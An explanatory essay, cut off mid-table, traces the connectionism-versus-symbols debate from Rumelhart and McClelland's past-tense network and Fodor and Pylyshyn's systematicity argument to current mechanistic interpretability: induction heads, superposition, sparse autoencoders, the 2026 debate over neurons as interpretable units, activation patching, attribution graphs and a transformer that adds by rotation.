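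A smaller network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The output should keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception among the 18 patterns is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on just 2-5-8 and 1-4-7, and it did fairly well on both. After ten rounds with all 18 patterns, it wrongly applied the swap to 1-4-7. By 500 rounds, the connections from input units 1 and 4 to output 7 had become strong enough to override the swap for this pattern without causing errors on similar ones, such as 1-5-7.

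The full simulation followed the same course. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times each. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. For about the first 20 of these rounds, forms like "comed" were stronger than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. After that the correct forms recovered. On 86 verbs it had not been trained on, the network got more than 90 per cent of the sound features right, and it even produced "wept" and "clung".

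In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince criticized the model in detail. Of the 86 new verbs, 72 were regular. The correct past tense was among the network's reasonably strong candidates for 60 of these, but it was the only such candidate for just 48. Pinker and Prince counted the other 24, or 33 per cent, as failures and considered 20 of them serious. The network had no strong candidate for "jump" or "pump", and it produced "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, which argues for a symbolic learning program instead, includes the irregular verbs and finds that the network's answers were wrong or ambiguous for 37 of the 86.

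Pinker and Prince traced the failures to the network's lack of a variable. The rule "add -ed to the stem" applies to any stem, whatever it sounds like. The network had only connections between particular sounds and nothing that stood for "any stem", so it could fail on a verb whose sounds were too unlike those in its training.

They also objected to the training schedule, in which the share of regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 per cent just before the network began to make childlike errors. In records of four children's speech, the share stayed near 50 per cent before and during the stage when the children said "comed" and "goed". They also sketched a learner that tries out explicit rules, strengthens those that fit more verbs and lets them compete. It can make the same errors, so the errors alone aren't evidence for networks over rules.

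The objection about failures applies mainly to the 1986 model. Kirov (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, reports that newer networks avoid most of the problems without any simplification of the task. McClelland and Patterson list findings that people acquire the regular past tense gradually and that their use of it depends on a verb's sound and meaning, which is evidence against a rule that considers only whether a word is a verb stem. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had won. The networks show that one mechanism can handle both regular and irregular verbs. This explains how children might do it, but the mismatch in the training schedule is a reason not to treat the 1986 model as more than a possible explanation.

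### The systematicity dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn meant their own argument to apply to every network, however well it performed. The argument starts from the observation that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Unlike any native speaker, someone who learns a language from a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

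A symbolic account explains this easily, since both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. A network could represent the two thoughts by unrelated patterns, which would make it a coincidence that everyone who can think one can also think the other. Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If networks don't guarantee systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of thought. If they guarantee it by implementing symbols and rules, then the symbols and rules explain it, and the network only implements them.

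Fodor and Pylyshyn show that having a feature for each role, such as "John as subject" and "Mary as object", does not avoid the dilemma, because such features cannot always distinguish thoughts with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would have the same features as "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". Features such as "John as the one who loves Mary" would tell them apart, but the system would then need about as many features as there are sentences.

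Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is weakest in its claim that symbolic systems guarantee systematicity. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) defend the argument but accept that someone could write a symbolic system in which only John can be a subject. They reply that this takes an extra restriction, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. That is an advantage, but a smaller one than a guarantee, and it doesn't rule out a network whose design also makes it systematic by default.

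Goodale and Mascarenhas also stress that behaving systematically isn't enough to explain why minds are systematic. Suppose a language has only four sentences and a mind stores them as a list. That mind will handle all four, but the list doesn't explain why no mind has only three of them.

### Binding John to a role

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, set out to build structure into distributed representations. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he represents each thing by a vector and each role by another. To bind a thing to its role, the network multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second. It then adds up the results for all the roles.

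Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of the person loved (1, −1), so that the verb is part of the roles. Each binding then takes four units:

| Unit | John as lover | Mary as loved | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name number × first role number | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| First name number × second role number | 1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
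| Second name number × first role number | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second name number × second role number | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the network had just added the two names, it would have got (4, 3) for both sentences. With binding, the sentences differ, and the network can recover who loves whom. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", we multiply the first two units by the lover's role numbers and add the results, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. Doing the same with the last two units gives 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing both sums by 2, the sum of the squares of the role's numbers, gives (1, 2), which is John. The same steps with the other role's numbers, (1, −1), give (3, 1), which is Mary.

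A network can also process the whole pattern without separating it into parts. Reversing the sign of the second and fourth units turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". This works for any two names, so the operation depends on structure, as the definition of a symbolic account requires. But no unit or group of units in the pattern for "John loves Mary" is the pattern for John.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that only parts that are really present can cause anything, and that John is not present in such a pattern. In the example, though, changing John's vector would change the units and whatever the network does with them. A part no longer has to occupy a place of its own. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argue more generally that connectionists use structured representations, so structure cannot be the main point of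 disagreement.

Binding uses many units. With 100 numbers per name and 10 per role, a binding needs 1,000 units, and in the simplest scheme each further level of embedding multiplies that by ten. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky agreed that systematicity, which symbolic systems have with almost no extra work, takes considerable ingenuity to build into a network. His design shows that some networks can be systematic by default, but not that training an ordinary network produces anything similar.

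### Tests with new combinations

Researchers test this with compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into actions. In one test, the training commands include examples such as "walk twice" but use "jump" only on its own, and the network must then carry out "jump twice". Recurrent networks, which have loops like Elman's, failed this test almost completely. According to *CompoST* (2025), they succeeded only when the test commands closely resembled those in training.

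Another benchmark, COGS, uses English sentences. The network has to turn "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that identifies the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as what it ate. Some tests put a noun in a role it never had in training, which is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that early transformers scored 96 to 99 per cent on sentences like those in training but only 16 to 35 per cent on the new kinds of sentence.

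In 2023 Lake and Baroni said they had met the systematicity challenge with a different kind of training. Each training item was a tiny invented language with a few examples and a question. If "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a green one and "dax blicket" three red ones, then "fep blicket" should mean three green ones. The meanings changed from item to item, so the transformer had to work them out from the examples in its input.

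Goodale and Mascarenhas tested Lake and Baroni's best-generalising model on 100 new questions from the same language design, each with every possible assignment of words to colours. It answered 51 perfectly, 24 some of the time and 25 never. Its accuracy also depended on details that shouldn't matter, such as which colour it had to generalise to. On one question it was right 62 per cent of the time when that colour was green, but only 16 per cent when it was yellow. It could learn a word for any number of repetitions from two to eight, the range in its training, but not for nine or even one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new models without any rules of length four, the models couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times.

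This is strong evidence that the model had not acquired general rules. Nobody has given these new questions to people, although Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. They also note that GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, got 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task. More recent language models are far more capable, so that score is weak evidence of how they would do.

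Scores on the older benchmarks are now much higher. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many methods score nearly perfectly on SCAN and COGS but need extra training data or special designs that nobody has shown to work at larger scale. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59 per cent on SCAN for a system that trained on random grammars and received SCAN's grammar as input. Ordinary transformers trained on SCAN itself still failed on longer commands and new templates. The benchmarks are still used, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to SCAN, COGS and two others.

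Even a perfect score would show only that a network behaves systematically. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes this from having systematic representations, which Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out whether it has them.

### How an induction head continues a pattern

The clearest case inside a language model is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022. It is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Take the text "Zib Qua saw Tor Zib", made of five tokens, where "Zib" and "Qua" are invented names. The model can predict that "Qua" comes next in this way:

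1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Qua" now also encodes that "Zib" came before it.
2. At the last "Zib", the induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches any position whose predecessor was "Zib".
3. The key at "Qua" matches, so the head attends mostly to "Qua".
4. The head copies the identity of "Qua" into the stream at the last position, which raises the probability of "Qua" as the next token.

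With an invented score of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise, softmax gives these attention weights:

| Token | Predecessor | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zib | None | 0 | 0.017 |
| Qua | Zib | 4 | 0.932 |
| saw | Qua | 0 | 0.017 |
| Tor | saw | 0 | 0.017 |
| Zib | Tor | 0 | 0.017 |

The head doesn't need to have seen "Zib Qua" in training, because it only compares the current token with each position's predecessor. Researchers check this by giving models a random sequence of tokens twice. A model with induction heads predicts most tokens well the second time. In small models, switching these heads off removed much of the models' ability to learn from earlier text. For large models, the evidence from 2022 was mostly correlational.

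The heads follow the rule "if A came before and B followed it, then after A predict B". A and B are variables, which Pinker and Prince found missing from the past-tense network. The first head also does something like Smolensky's binding. At "Qua", the stream holds "Qua" in the role of current token and "Zib" in the role of previous token, in different directions so that they don't get mixed up.

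The lack of a written instruction to this effect in the model is no objection, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a symbolic machine's rules can be hard-wired, as long as the expressions they work on are explicit. A better objection is that the heads handle only one relation, which token follows which, and can't by themselves represent a clause inside another clause. They also work by degrees, since the attention weight on "Qua" is 0.932 rather than 1, and other parts of the model may make a different token more likely. The most reasonable description is that the two heads implement a simple rule inside a system that need not be symbolic as a whole.

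### Rival or implementation?

Pinker and Prince distinguish two ways a network could relate to a rule. In "implementational" connectionism, networks provide the basic operations that make up the rules, and both descriptions are true at their own levels, much as in Marr's scheme. In "eliminative" connectionism, the rule is only a rough summary, and the real explanation is in the weights. They point out that nobody calls a program an approximate description of what a computer does. If a network departs from a rule in some cases, and nothing inside it corresponds to the rule's steps, it is an alternative to the rule rather than an implementation of it.

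The second condition matters because departures alone don't settle the question. People make mistakes in long sums even when they know how to carry, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would attribute this to limited memory or attention. Pencil and paper help with such mistakes, which suggests that people do have the rule. The errors in Lake and Baroni's model look different because they followed how often each length appeared in training, which we wouldn't expect from a rule for repeating things. For this model, the weights and training data are the better explanation.

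In 1988 Smolensky argued against discarding approximate rules altogether, comparing them to Newton's laws, which remain useful although quantum mechanics is more accurate. An approximate rule can likewise explain why a network is usually right, but it shouldn't be used to explain the exceptions.

When a network does match a rule closely, Fodor and Pylyshyn draw the opposite conclusion. They regard the internal states of a mere implementation as "irrelevant for psychological theory" (quoted in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, 2025). But Pinker and Prince allow for a middle position, in which the operations that networks perform easily lead theorists to propose different symbols and rules than they would otherwise have proposed. On this view, an implementation can be evidence about which rules a system follows.

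However convincing Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is for people, it is much less convincing for language models. Nobody programmed a transformer with a rule for continuing patterns, so researchers who find two heads that implement one have learned something about how the model works. The same would be true of a circuit that carries a 1 when adding numbers. We can predict "Qua" after the second "Zib" from the rule alone, but we need the mechanism to explain why switching off a head in an earlier layer would stop the model from following the rule.

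## Which parts explain a model: neurons, features or circuits?

Attention heads are convenient parts for an explanation, because the transformer's designers put them there and researchers can switch them off one at a time. MLPs are harder to explain. Their obvious parts are artificial neurons, and if each neuron stood for one recognisable property, people could explain an MLP by listing the properties and the connections between neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes this ideal for an image classifier, in which one neuron would be active only for red and another only for a left-facing curve. For several years many researchers thought that real neurons were too far from this ideal, so they worked instead with features that a second network extracts. In late 2026 several groups argued that neurons had been good enough all along.

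### Neurons with more than one job

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes two attempts from 2023. In a study at Anthropic, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

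The leading explanation was superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is about bridges, cooking or tennis. It can give the topics three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

- bridges: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tennis: (−0.5, −0.87)

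The model represents a text on several topics as the sum of those topics' directions. To check for a topic, it multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in the topic's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with 0.

| Topics in the text | Stored pair | Result for bridges | Result for cooking | Result for tennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
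| Bridges and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when a text has one topic, gives weak results for two and fails for three. If each topic independently appears in one text in 100, then 99 per cent of the texts that have any of these topics have just one, so the failures hardly matter. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained tiny networks to store five features in two numbers. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features often occurred together, but stored more of them when they were rare.

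In the example, the first number is 1 for bridges and −0.5 for either cooking or tennis, so a unit that held this number would have no single topic. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic units, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats it as only one possible explanation of observed polysemanticity. For example, two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't overlap, yet both units respond to both features.

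### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Call one such vector h.
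2. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature activations, f = ReLU(Wh + b).
3. A decoder multiplies each feature activation fᵢ by a direction dᵢ that belongs to that feature and adds up the results. The sum, ĥ, is the SAE's reconstruction of h.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, and the constant λ sets how heavily.
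5. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label.

The penalty on activity makes the result readable. In the example of the three topics, the pair (1, 0) equals 1 × bridges, but it also equals 1.5 × bridges + 0.5 × cooking + 0.5 × tennis. The penalty is λ for the first version and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one topic. The penalty builds in the assumption that the model itself uses only a few features at a time.

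Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and found millions of features. The most famous is for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that it was active for English mentions of the bridge's name, discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and images of it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this sensitivity and distinguish it from specificity, because a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also be active in these cases. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was specific too, since it reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present, though it was sometimes weakly active for similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco.

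Templeton and colleagues also changed the feature's activation to see what effect the feature had, a technique called steering. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it was an AI and didn't have one. With the feature fixed at ten times its normal maximum, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and its cables. It also brought conversations on other topics back to the bridge.

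Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is more than a by-product, and that it does for the model some of what a concept does for a person. The intervention shows that the direction affects what the model writes. But the experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum, which never occurs in normal use, so it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature's label fits only strong activations, because most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

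### The trouble with a second model

An SAE's features are parts of the SAE, so an explanation in terms of them applies to the language model only as far as the reconstruction ĥ can replace h. In 2024 it was a poor replacement. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs into a model's residual stream usually made the model predict about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore still contributed a good deal to the model's predictions. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several SAEs at once, and their errors could add up.

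The number of features also depends on the researcher's choices. A larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right.

Researchers also risk finding meaningful-looking features where none exist. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the software made many comparisons and did not correct for those that would succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem. SAEs, and even some methods based on interventions, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such networks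 have no abilities to explain, so a readable list of features isn't by itself evidence that anyone understands how a trained model works.

### Neuron poles and the return to neurons

Neurons avoid the first of these problems because they are parts of the original model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers could describe a model's behaviour with about as few neurons as SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject.

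Most current models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums, g and u, instead of one. The activation is SiLU(g) × u. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to 0. If g is 4 and u is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If u is −2 instead, it is about −7.9. If g is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is close to 0 for either value of u. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of that vector.

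A neuron pole is one of the two signs of a neuron's activation. Researchers who use the term count every neuron as two units because the positive and negative poles respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input, so they need not be related. Some neurons that seem to have two functions may have one per pole.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly released model, that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure how much clearer models have become, because the 2023 project used a different model, different tools and a different standard.

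Cammarata, who had earlier helped to rebuild curve detectors by hand, also re-examined the evidence from image networks. InceptionV1's last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. After improvements to the network's design, with its size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He and Chris Olah had also found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. These findings may not generalise to other networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, the directions along which activations varied most gave more complete and understandable explanations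 than single neurons did.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is convincing when someone has followed the neuron's development through training. But it makes "one job" a loose term, because a chain of small steps can link almost any two things, and someone who looks for a chain afterwards will often find one.

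### Two tests of what neurons do

On 10 November, Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published a technical companion to his essay. In that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many small MLPs in a layer, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to 0, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 1.7, that would reduce the typical probability of the correct token from about 18 to 17 per cent.

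They then traced which earlier parts drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped the times it was active into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Another model, given the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is not very demanding, because a rough label such as "American places" would probably also separate passages about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, simulation, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. Agents also used the descriptions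 to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic. But in both cases it raises the probability of "John", which an automatic description based on its inputs had missed.

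Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns single occasions, so it does not rule out a neuron that serves one purpose in legal texts and another in recipes. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts depended on many neurons, and a researcher usually has to change a lot of them before the model gets a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

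### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of neurons with learned features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using features that are rarely active. In 13 openly available transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features that were near-copies of a single neuron pole. In the later layers of most of these models, the near-copies accounted for roughly half or more of all feature activity.

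The features that weren't copies of neurons did badly on two checks. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one layer of the model Gemma 3 4B twice, from different random starting weights. Of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared in the second run, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron copies alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

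A replacement MLP made of only the most active neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. This required a small trained correction, so even the case for neurons relied on a slightly altered model. Transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, which suggests that some of what they learn doesn't affect what the model writes.

Learned features still had advantages. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the best matching feature and the best matching neuron, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The phrase appeared in the feature's text 76 per cent of the time and almost never in the neuron's. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder combined neurons into a clean feature for the colour. It is uncertain whether the model itself ever uses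 that combination as a unit.

### Thresholds, model size and choice of text

A neuron seems more polysemantic when researchers count its weaker activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to steam engines and voyages in general. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when weaker activations were included. The number of meanings also depends on how the activations are grouped. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to split a neuron's activity into groups by meaning, and one version found about five groups per neuron in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Someone else might count the same five groups as variations of one function. The 90 per cent figure is therefore limited evidence until researchers agree on a counting rule before they examine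 the neurons.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the result about weak activations on 23 open models. The question was how many neurons each model must keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

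| Family | Size of models (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 286,000 neurons for a single token cover everything that goes into the prediction, including grammar, topic and style. Nobody could follow an explanation with that many parts, but an explanation of one ability needs only the neurons that make a difference to it. This is why verb agreement can involve 100 neurons while a whole prediction involves 286,000. A complete explanation does become harder to grasp as models grow, because the number of neurons rises.

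inneratom-ai also objects that Goodfire left one expert untouched, the shared one that every token passes through. When that expert counts too, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, where the published figure implies 8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them.

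In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand models partly to foresee odd behaviour, and asks how neuron descriptions would do on gibberish, newly invented patterns and prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The concern seems right, since a description that holds only for ordinary text summarises past behaviour more than it explains a mechanism.

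### What would decide between them

Part of the dispute may come from assuming that features are stored the same way throughout the model. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts that features overlap in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the stream requires more compression. In the standard transformer of 2017, each MLP had 2,048 neurons writing to a stream of only 512 numbers, so their output directions had to overlap. But overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If this is correct, neurons are the natural parts of an MLP, and something like an SAE is still useful for the stream.

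Circuits can't replace neurons or features as the basic parts of a model, because a circuit is made of neurons or features. A circuit is how those parts are organised, and what a neuron does often becomes clear only from what activates it and what uses its output. The boundaries between circuits are also unsettled, as *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues.

Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network depends on the purpose. They would judge each division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The results so far vary with the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

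Some comparisons would be useful whatever the explanation is for. Researchers could write descriptions of neurons, learned features and random directions, then ask people who don't know which is which to predict what happens on deliberately strange texts when each is switched off. Goodfire already uses random directions as a baseline, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90 per cent claim.

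Another test is whether similar neurons reappear when the language model is trained again from new random weights. Retraining is necessary because analysing the same model again would always find the same neurons. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random weights, and found that only about 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had consistent counterparts in the other models. The share might be higher in newer models, since GPT-2 is small and its neurons have no gates. The result is evidence against the idea that training always divides the work among the same neurons. It doesn't show that neurons are the wrong parts for explaining one particular model, because two networks can do the same job with different parts.

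## Mechanisms found for arithmetic, fact recall and planning

Researchers have traced how a model's parts work together to perform a few tasks, including addition, recalling a fact in two steps and choosing a rhyme in advance. The most complete explanation is of a tiny network that only does addition.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a specific location in a model carries the information that determines its answer. It requires two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas".

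1. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt, but at one place, such as the output of layer 10 at the last token, insert the saved activations.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".
4. Repeat this for other layers and tokens.

Researchers often measure the movement in logits, the raw scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Austin" is 4 higher than the logit for "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt and 4 lower on the Oakland prompt. If the patch cuts the difference on the Dallas prompt from 4 to 2, it has moved the answer a quarter of the way (2 out of 8). Both prompts ask for a capital, so any movement must come from the difference between the cities.

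In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant of this method on facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They scrambled the model's input for the name, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the middle-layer MLP activations at the last token of the name did the most to recover the answer "Seattle".

A successful patch shows where the decisive information passes, but not how the model uses it. Patching a whole layer also replaces thousands of numbers at once.

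### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead to one predicted token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from a replacement model, in which features learned by a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLP neurons. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features.

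Two adjustments then fit the replacement model to the prompt under study. Researchers add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, in the form of "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a simple sum. Every earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. With invented numbers, the input to a feature that promotes "Austin" might be:

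| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Error nodes | | | −0.3 |

The total is 2.8. If the feature has a threshold of 2, it is active, but it would have stayed inactive if either "Texas" or "say a capital" had been missing. The graph shows each contribution as an arrow.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

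The result is a hypothesis, because the replacement model may reach the same answer through different steps than the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or swapping a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which is 17 more than a full turn, so the answer is 17.

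They found that the network converts each number a into waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where

w = 2πk / 113

and the whole number k is the number of times the wave repeats over the 113 numbers. A cosine and a sine together specify a point on a circle, so each number becomes an angle. The network then adds the angles in three steps:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, supplies the cosines and sines of both numbers, a and b.
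2. The attention part and the MLP multiply and combine them, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The final matrix gives every possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer c always scores 1, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns. For example, with k = 1, 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2 degrees. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is equivalent to 54.2 degrees, the angle for the correct answer, 17.

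One slow wave is not enough, though, because with k = 1 the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five faster waves, which separate neighbouring answers much better:

| k | Score for 17 | Score for 18 |
|---|---|---|
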